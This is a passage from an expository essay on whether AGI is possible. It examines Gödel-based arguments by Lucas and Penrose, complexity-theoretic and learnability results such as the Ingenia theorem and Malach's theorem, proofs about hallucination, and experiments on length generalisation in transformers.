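An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would correspond to a new system with a Gödel sentence of its own. The same happens if the engineer adds a rule that generates endlessly many Gödel sentences. Alan Turing had already objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, not all machines at once. Lucas replied that he does not need to beat them all at once, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and he can then find a Gödel sentence that this machine cannot prove.

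Lucas (2003) explains in a retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, why he used Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's simpler theorem about machines. Gödel's theorem shows that the unprovable sentence is also true, and Lucas thinks that questions of truth bear on the nature of mind. His argument depends on whether a person can see that the sentence is true, and most objections concern that step.

### Consistency and error

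Gödel proved that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Formal systems of the usual kind can prove this conditional too. A person does better than the machine only by also knowing that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People have good reasons to believe that familiar systems of arithmetic are consistent, but it is much less clear that they could know this about a system complex enough to match a human mind. If the mind is itself a consistent system of this kind, people cannot prove its consistency within that system.

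Lucas answers that people can argue informally for their own consistency and could not think without assuming it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* replies that having to assume something does not make it true. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

The comparison is also unequal, because Lucas asks the machine about its own system and the person about somebody else's. C. H. Whiteley applied the same test to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. An inability of this kind therefore need not indicate inferior intelligence, though the example does not show that Lucas is a machine.

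Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on it. Lucas objected that an inconsistent machine would assert any statement, whereas people correct their contradictions when they notice them. In his view, people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and a machine that corrects its mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

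That last claim is doubtful. Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops any that lead to contradictions. Lucas notes that Gödel's theorem applies as long as some procedure can list the added axioms. But there may be no procedure that lists the statements such a machine will never drop, because in general nobody can tell whether a statement will never lead to a contradiction. A language model is even less like Lucas's theorem-proving machine, since it produces both true and false statements and sometimes retracts them.

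Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem: either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or the one that does is too complex for people to understand. A large neural network makes the second possibility easy to imagine. Its developers have a complete list of its weights, but the list does not show which mathematical statements the network would accept, let alone whether those statements are consistent.

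Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would not rule out AGI as most of its supporters define it. Lucas accepts that machines can imitate any particular mental behaviour and outperform people at much of it. He argues that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior, and he calls the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling". He also allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might begin "to have a mind of its own", though he would then no longer call it a machine. A system that matched humans at every task except asserting its own Gödel sentence would still be an AGI by any of the performance-based definitions.

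### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later version, the reasoner considers their own mind instead of a machine somebody else has described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
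3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But under the original assumption, F′ captures my reasoning, so it should be able to prove whatever I can. This is a contradiction, and no formal system can capture my reasoning.

A contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Penrose rejects the assumption that a formal system captures his reasoning, but he could instead reject the assumption that he knows his reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this second assumption the weakest point, and argues that it leads to a contradiction by itself.

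The history of mathematics also counts against the claim. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument covers only what they regard as "unassailably" true. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, finds this notion too vague. For 11 years, for example, a competent mathematician could have regarded Kempe's proof as unassailable.

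Penrose concludes that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, which amounts to rejecting the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Known quantum physics would not be enough, since quantum computers cannot compute anything that Turing machines can't. He therefore expects a new physical theory and suggests that the relevant processes occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Stanley Klein objects that the brain is too warm and its proteins too flexible for quantum effects to have much influence on neuron firing. Chalmers adds that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept Penrose's physics.

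Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. He apparently believed that the mind surpasses machines, but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

Even non-computable processes in the brain would not rule out a program that gives the same replies as a person in conversations up to a certain length. David Boyer argued that a machine could contain a person's entire lifetime output, because that output is finite. Lucas replied that what matters is everything a living person could do, not the record of what they did. Aaronson's finite table of possible conversations answers this objection, because it covers everything a person could say in conversations up to a chosen length. Penrose's physics could therefore mean, at most, that every program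 that gives the same replies is too large to build.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith make a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and in their essay of October 2026. They are materialists and do not rely on Gödel. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence. In their view, intelligence comes from a human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They call this a complex system, meaning that it keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its environment, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics, they say, can describe such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.

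The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the average over one sufficiently long history equals the average over all possible histories. If the averages differ, or one history has no stable average, the process is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

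The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and one of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, average wealth rises to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents left. Only about 14% of players finish with more than $100, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

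Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of data, and the usual mathematical guarantees apply only if the model is later used on data from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future data always differ from the training sample, and good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

However, the gamble is easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and a program can work out that the typical player loses and advise against playing. Non-ergodicity therefore does not make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to complex systems, which they say lack the regular patterns that make the gamble easy to model. Their argument depends mostly on this claim about missing patterns, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish.

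### Does matching intelligence require a model of it?

Landgrebe and Smith make two objections to the argument from physics besides the point that the principle is unproven. One is that simulating a brain would require equations and starting conditions for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the environment that constantly affects them. Nobody could measure all this. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if these data were known. Their position is thus compatible with the premise that a program with human-level intelligence exists, and they deny only that anyone can obtain it. When they write that processes nobody can model "are not computable", they use the term in a different sense from Turing's.

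This is a strong objection to building AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but language models do not depend on such a copy. Training sets their weights, so no engineer has to write down how people produce language. Evolution also produced human brains without an equation for a brain or for the environment. Building something with abilities similar to a system's therefore does not always require an exact model of that system.

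Landgrebe and Smith count language models among the partial models of complex systems, and they argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. As evidence, they note that even partly disturbing the brain, for example with drugs, impairs its function. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but not that a system with a different design needs the same parts. Even if a complete model is impossible, how much a partial model can do is an empirical question.

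Their other objection is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history and could not predict an open environment. The person whose brain is simulated has the same limits. If the simulation found forecasting as hard as that person does but responded equally well, it would have human-level intelligence.

The argument from changing data has a similar problem, because people also learn from limited past experience. A doctor trains on earlier patients and then treats new ones as diseases and treatments change, and no theorem guarantees that the doctor will succeed. If the lack of a guarantee proved that a learner must fail, it would rule out human learning too.

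Landgrebe and Smith avoid this conclusion by saying that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But they also hold that the brain is a material system. If both claims are true, at least one physical system copes with non-ergodic surroundings without a complete mathematical model of them. They would need to identify what allows the brain to do this and show that no artificial system could have it. Pointing to a general lack of suitable models does not identify that feature.

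They make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, so models constantly receive and handle sequences they have never seen. A more reasonable reading is that models will fail in situations that differ enough from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, although those games have fixed rules.

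In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith add the argument that nobody could ever supply training data for the practical skills that people exercise without conscious thought. This is a reasonable doubt about learning such skills from text, but a robot that learns by trial and error produces its own data, much as a child does when learning to walk.

### Proofs that every model must make errors

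Some computer scientists have used computability theory to argue that language models in particular have limits. *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treats a model as a program that always gives an answer. It defines hallucination as any difference between the model's answers and those of a function f that gives the one correct answer to every question.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method behind many impossibility results in mathematics. Suppose there is a list of models and a list of questions, both of which a program can generate. The first entries might look like this, with numbers as answers:

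| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Adding one to each number on the diagonal (4, 2 and 5) gives the correct answers. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. The function f that gives these answers is computable, because a program can run the relevant model and add one to its answer. Xu and colleagues list every stage of a model's training as a separate model, so further training does not produce a model that answers every question correctly.

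A small change to the construction makes every model on the list wrong infinitely often. Let the correct answer to question i be one more than the largest answer that models 0 to i give to it. For question 2 in the table, this is 10. Model k is now wrong about question k and every later question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) repeats the basic construction, but its proof of infinitely many errors contains a slip. The model to be contradicted on question k is given by the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. This remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model on the list only once.

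These proofs define the correct answers to be different from the models' answers. The answer to a real question, such as what the capital of France is, does not depend on what a model says. For any single computable f, the program that computes f answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore shows that no single model can be right under every computable definition of the correct answers, but it does not show that there is a computable subject on which every model must fail.

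The construction also applies to people. Suppose a person takes the place of model 0, and the correct answer to each question is defined as one more than the number that person would give. The person is then wrong about every question, whether or not human thought is computable. Whiteley's sentence about Lucas relies on the same trick. If a computable function describes the person's answers, then f is computable and the theorem applies to that person exactly as it does to a language model. Otherwise, f may not be computable. The proofs therefore cannot show that language models are inferior to humans if humans are computable.

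Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as knowledge bases or human control. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, because an error on a function designed to contradict the model does not imply an error on any particular medical or engineering task. They also note that a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer, and that the theorem does not apply if the model receives information about f from outside its training examples. A database that somebody keeps filling with correct answers would supply such information, but the theorem would still apply to a model with only a calculator, because the two together are one fixed program.

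Mohsin and colleagues give a second proof, in which the correct answers do not depend on the model. Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether a given program halts, and is wrong in only finitely many cases. A program could then look up the correct answers for those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. This program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

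This limit concerns a real mathematical question, but it too applies to every computable reasoner, and there is no evidence that people can exceed it. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742. A person can answer "I don't know", and so can a model unless its instructions force it to choose.

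Infinitely many errors may also be very rare. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinite set of questions can have an arbitrarily small probability. For example, suppose half of all questions asked were one character long, a quarter two characters, an eighth three, and so on. There would be infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 characters, but a model that was wrong only about those would make a mistake on about one in a million of the questions asked.

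Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of a false answer as small as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the questions are likely to be. They conclude that when models make false statements often enough to cause trouble, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than a limit proved by a diagonal argument. But their result assumes nothing about how the correct answers relate to one another, so a learner cannot rely on any pattern to infer new answers from those it has seen. In the worst case, it therefore needs examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask.

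## Whether general intelligence can be learned from data

Suppose some program matches human intelligence and a transformer with suitable weights would run it. Developers would still have to find those weights. The universality proofs construct weights by hand, but nobody knows how to do that for intelligence, so the question is whether training can find them.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they imply. Some imply, for example, that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it takes too long, or that a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprising number reduce to the last of these, including LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is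 whether training on text would produce it.

### Why suitable weights are not enough

Parity shows that a function can be very hard to learn even when a small network can compute it. Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, labeled with the parity of the bits at certain positions. The positions are the same in every example, but the learner is not told which they are and has to work them out. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of positions, and for each set, a small network with the right weights computes the label perfectly.

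Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidate sets, so slightly more than 100 examples usually leave only one. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, finds the positions quickly, in about a million steps, by treating each example as an equation.

Gradient descent has much more trouble learning parities. Any two different sets of positions give the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so a guess with 49 of 50 positions right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right. Because small improvements do not raise the score, gradient descent has almost no information about how to adjust the network. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that no method that learns only from noisy averages over the data can find hidden parities efficiently, and gradient descent on large batches of examples is close to such a method. Successful learning therefore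 depends on the training method as well as on the network and the data.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim, that no method can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from examples. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone can find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

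In a thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as the learning method has time to use, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a human might show in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to use samples from a distribution D to find a program A, no larger than a given limit K, that satisfies

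Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(n). For example, if four of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is about 0.4%, and with a margin of one percentage point the program has to succeed about 1.4% of the time. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be very small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

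The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples consist of a string x of n bits and a single bit y, and there is a size limit k. Somebody guarantees that one of two cases holds:

1. An efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

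For n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in the second case is about three in ten billion, so every program within the limit does barely better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that most theorists believe have none.

Van Rooij and her co-authors then show that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

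1. Treat each string x as a situation and the bit y as the appropriate behaviour, and set K = k.
2. Run M on samples to obtain a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best result.
5. Answer "case 1" if that program is clearly better than chance, and "case 2" otherwise.

In case 1, a good program exists, so in a reasonable share of runs M must find one that beats chance. In case 2, no program within the size limit beats chance, so M cannot return one. Even if M achieves 51% accuracy in only one run out of 100, the procedure gives the right answer more than 99% of the time with 500 runs, 200,000 test samples per run and a cut-off at 50.5%. A fast M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If such problems have no fast solution, even one that uses random choices, then no fast M exists.

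Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that apparent successes are "decoys" that would fail stricter tests. They argue that developers cannot avoid the result by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately, because building the parts and joining them efficiently would be an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

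### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between this theorem and its interpretation. He explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D has two meanings in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and her co-authors introduce the learning problem, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those artificial data, which would make it useless for solving Perfect-vs-Chance.

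The appendix of the original paper avoids this problem by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can then work, but it concerns a method that learns from any examples a fast program could generate. That is a much stronger ability than learning to behave like a human. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but not to learn.

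Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" and conclude that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a single problem of limited size, and that an intractable problem may still be solvable when it is small. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for images of any size, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

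A problem that is hard in general can be easy in special cases. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to find true and false values that meet a list of logical conditions. It is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists if no condition involves more than two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Similarly, an argument that human behaviour is hard to learn has to use facts about human behaviour.

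The proof covers only distributions from which a fast program could draw samples, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Human behaviour presumably has this property if the brain is an efficient computer, but so do many distributions that are nothing like human behaviour. For example, a program can easily encrypt messages with a secret key, but learning to predict the encrypted text from examples would amount to breaking the cipher.

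A more promising repair starts from the fact that people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the artificial data in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that the working on the paper would then be part of the data and could make learning easier. Without the working, the task could become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, the learner might have to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a key it never sees. Other humans cannot do that either, so a system could fail at it and still be an AGI.

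The reduction also depends on the size limit. In case 2, no program of size k beats chance, but a larger one might. If M could return a program ten times as large as the smallest one that works, M's success would no longer show which case holds. The theorem as stated leaves open whether a developer with plenty of memory could learn the same data with a larger program.

Van Rooij and colleagues also hold that existing AI systems cannot meet even the low standard in their definition. This does not follow, because a method that fails on some distributions can succeed on others. The claim is also implausible on an ordinary reading of the standard. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly only 1% of the time would beat chance by nearly one percentage point. Strictly speaking, the definition concerns what happens as situations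 grow without limit, so no test at a particular size could show whether a system meets it.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Their theorem does count against the optimistic argument by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a network can learn from examples to approximate any computable function. If that means learning in feasible time, it conflicts with standard assumptions in complexity theory.

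### Inductive bias

Because so many functions are unlearnable, we need to explain why learning is possible at all. Consider a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of three bits, and a learner that has seen the answers for six of the eight strings. There are four ways to fill in the other two answers, and all of them fit the data. If every function is equally likely, any learner's prediction about an unseen string has a 50% chance of being right. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this by showing that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

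A related argument compares the number of functions with the number of models. Listing the answers of an arbitrary yes-or-no function on 50-bit strings takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁵. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so most of these functions match no setting of its weights. Mohsin and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that any finite model must make errors on information that has no pattern to compress.

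The blog post *counting arguments and ai* points out that such arguments matter only if people pick problems at random from all possible ones. Real problems tend to resemble one another, so a technique that works on one often works on others. A learner can exploit this if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner carries over to the rest. This helps with photographs but would not help if the labels were arbitrary.

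Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that finding one is impossible. Children provide some evidence that good biases exist, because they are born with biases that evolution produced and learn human behaviour from limited experience. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with a child's biases, so if no method could learn human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn it. The comparison is inexact because children also act and receive feedback, instead of only collecting examples of other people's behaviour.

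Guerzhoy (2026) makes a similar argument about evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident or the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that human intelligence is physical but infeasible to produce. It does not show that training on text is enough to produce it, since evolution had billions of years and selected organisms for survival rather than for imitating examples.

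### Learning from worked steps

Some positive results are as general as the Ingenia theorem. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if the training data contain the intermediate steps. The proof uses linear predictors, which choose each token by adding up weighted inputs, without the many layers of a transformer.

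The hidden parity problem shows why intermediate steps help so much. Suppose each example also includes a running total, the parity of the relevant bits seen so far. The total never changes at an irrelevant position, but it flips at a relevant position whenever the bit is 1. A single example with a 1 at a given position therefore shows whether that position is relevant, so the learner can check each of the 100 positions separately instead of searching through 10³⁰ sets. With 20 random examples, the chance that any position is never 1 is about one in 10,000.

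A linear predictor needs two tokens to compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, because no single weighted sum can distinguish that case from the others. If p is the running total and x is the next relevant bit, the predictor first writes a, which is 1 exactly when p + x is at least 2. It then writes the new total, which is 1 exactly when p + x − 2a is at least 1. The same approach works for other computations. For inputs of a given length, an efficient program corresponds to a circuit of manageable size, which the predictor can evaluate gate by gate, as in Li and colleagues' proof.

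Each token is then a small learning problem that standard methods can solve. If an answer takes T tokens and the learner gets each one wrong with probability at most 0.01/T, the whole answer is right at least 99% of the time. Longer answers require greater accuracy on each token, but the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with T.

Malach's theorem requires somebody to supply the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a function requires its length complexity, which is a resource like time or memory. Examples with the right steps reveal the algorithm, so the theorem shows that a predictor can learn a method from demonstrations, not that it can discover one. Textbooks, mathematical proofs and program logs contain many worked steps, but people rarely write down how they recognise a face or judge whether a plan is sensible, and nobody has the steps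 for an unsolved problem. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for steps that lead to a correct answer, but the model must then search for those steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find them.

The theorem is consistent with the Ingenia theorem, because Dr. Ingenia's data contain only situations and behaviours. Together, the two theorems suggest that what a model can learn from human text depends heavily on how much of their reasoning people wrote down.

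### From short examples to longer inputs

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so Malach's argument does not show that a model trained on short problems can solve longer ones. This ability, called length generalisation, matters for AGI because training data cannot include problems of every size. It also depends on inductive bias, because the learner has to choose among many rules that agree on all inputs of up to 50 symbols but disagree on longer ones.

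Huang and colleagues analyse this choice in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They study an idealised learner that sees the correct answers for all inputs up to half of some maximum length. Among the transformers that fit these answers, it picks the simplest or nearly the simplest. Its measure of simplicity penalises extra layers, large weights and heavy dependence on exact positions, among other things. Huang and colleagues prove that, for certain functions, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs up to the maximum length, provided that length is large enough.

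The functions for which this works are roughly those that a program can compute by counting symbols, comparing the counts, looking a fixed distance back and using position patterns that repeat at regular intervals. The programming language C-RASP describes such programs. Its limits lead to predictions about particular tasks:

| Task | Does the idealised learner extend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
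| Majority | Yes | Requires only a comparison of two counts |
| Copying a text in which no symbol repeats | Yes | The last symbol copied shows where to continue |
| Copying a text with repeated symbols | No guarantee | The same symbol occurs in several places, so the model has to match exact positions |
| Parity | No guarantee | Comparing counts does not show whether a count is even |
| Adding long numbers | No guarantee | The model has to line up digits that are far apart |

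These predictions apply when a model answers directly. If it can write intermediate steps, it can sometimes turn a task outside this class into a series of steps inside it. For example, numbering the symbols first would help a model copy a text with repeated symbols, because each symbol would then have a unique label.

The learner in this theory is much stronger than any real training procedure. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so no dataset could contain them all, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the simplest transformer that fits the data. The theorem therefore shows which rules the data and a preference for simplicity would select, but not whether training finds them.

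*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) combines this theory with universality. It proves that a transformer with chain of thought and information about the relative positions of tokens can run any program, even if each step has to be of the kind that the idealised learner extends to longer inputs. Without the positional information, the result holds for simpler inputs, such as a number written as a row of identical symbols, but not for all inputs.

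Counting is enough for universal computation because a machine with a few counters can compute anything a Turing machine can. The machine can add one to a counter, subtract one and check whether the counter is at zero. A transformer can imitate it by writing a plus or minus token for each change. The counter's value is the number of plus tokens less the number of minus tokens, so it is zero when the two are equal. C-RASP programs handle such comparisons well, however long the text becomes.

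The simulation can be slow, taking exponentially many tokens, because a counter machine has to store a whole tape as one number, which it reaches by adding one at a time. A tape of 100 binary squares can require a value of around 10³⁰. The result removes the possible objection that the weights needed for universal computation must be of a kind that cannot carry over to longer inputs. It does not show that ordinary training on text would produce such weights, or that a model could use them to solve hard problems in a reasonable time.

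### Facts without a pattern

Even a learner with an excellent inductive bias cannot infer a fact unconnected to anything else it knows, such as a person's birthday. A statistical argument by the OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues applies to ordinary facts of this kind, whereas the diagonal proofs define the correct answers so as to contradict the model.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and his co-authors compare generating true statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. A model that generates text also assigns probabilities to statements, so it can be used as a judge that accepts any statement with a high enough probability. If the model rarely generated false statements, it would be a good judge. So where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must generate errors. They prove that when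 half of the statements the model judges are true, the rate at which it generates false statements is at least twice its error rate as a judge, apart from some correction terms.

The error rate on questions about birthdays can be estimated from the training data. Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once. If you removed one fact at random, there would be a 20% chance that no other copy remained. A new question of the same kind therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being about a birthday the model has never seen. The model can only guess at those birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 attempts, so it should answer at least about 20% of new birthday questions incorrectly.

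Mohsin and colleagues also give a minimum number of examples for learning m unrelated facts. It grows in proportion to 1/ε² as the permitted error rate ε shrinks. This minimum is too high if the examples contain no errors. When all the facts are equally likely to come up, m × ln(m/δ) examples are enough to include all of them with probability 1 − δ, and a learner that memorises them then makes no mistakes. For 1,000 facts and a probability of 99%, this is about 11,500 examples. In practice, however, facts are not equally common, and web text mentions many of them only once or never.

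The bound by Kalai and his colleagues applies to a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated overall. It does not apply to every system. As they point out, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood.

Kalai and his co-authors argue that language models keep guessing after further training partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under these rules, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points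 on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

A model that abstains avoids giving false answers but still lacks the missing facts. This is hardly an obstacle to AGI under most definitions, since humans do not know strangers' birthdays either, and a person or a model with a search engine can look them up. Knowing when to abstain is harder, because the model has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. For a birthday, it only needs to recognise that it has not seen the date, but for a long chain of reasoning, it would have to notice that one of many steps may be wrong.

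## Tests of trained models on step-by-step computation

Researchers test trained models on long procedures, using tasks such as sums, puzzles and simulated machines, where a program can check every intermediate result. Scores depend heavily on whether the model can write out its steps and whether anything corrects its mistakes.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 small networks on 15 tasks, which they sorted by the Chomsky hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a finite-state machine. Context-free tasks also need a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item. Context-sensitive tasks need a tape of limited length, and tasks at the top level need the unlimited tape of a Turing machine.

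The networks trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and then faced inputs of 41 to 500. In the main experiments they could not read back their own output, so a transformer had to answer in a single pass. The score is the percentage of answer symbols that were correct, averaged over the longer inputs, for the best of ten training runs. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% as success. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

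| Task | Level | Guessing | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | Regular | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Reversing a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicating a string | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Adding binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
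| Sorting | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Recurrent networks mostly did as well as the hierarchy predicts for their type of memory. Transformers did not fit it at all. They passed only sorting and a regular task that amounts to comparing the first symbol with the last.

Delétang and colleagues suggested that these failures might imply hard limits on what larger models and more data can achieve. But all six tasks are in TC0, so the proved bound on a single pass does not explain them. The researchers hypothesized that the transformer failed because positions beyond 40 produce internal values that did not occur in training. They also cautioned that their training might have missed weights that would work.

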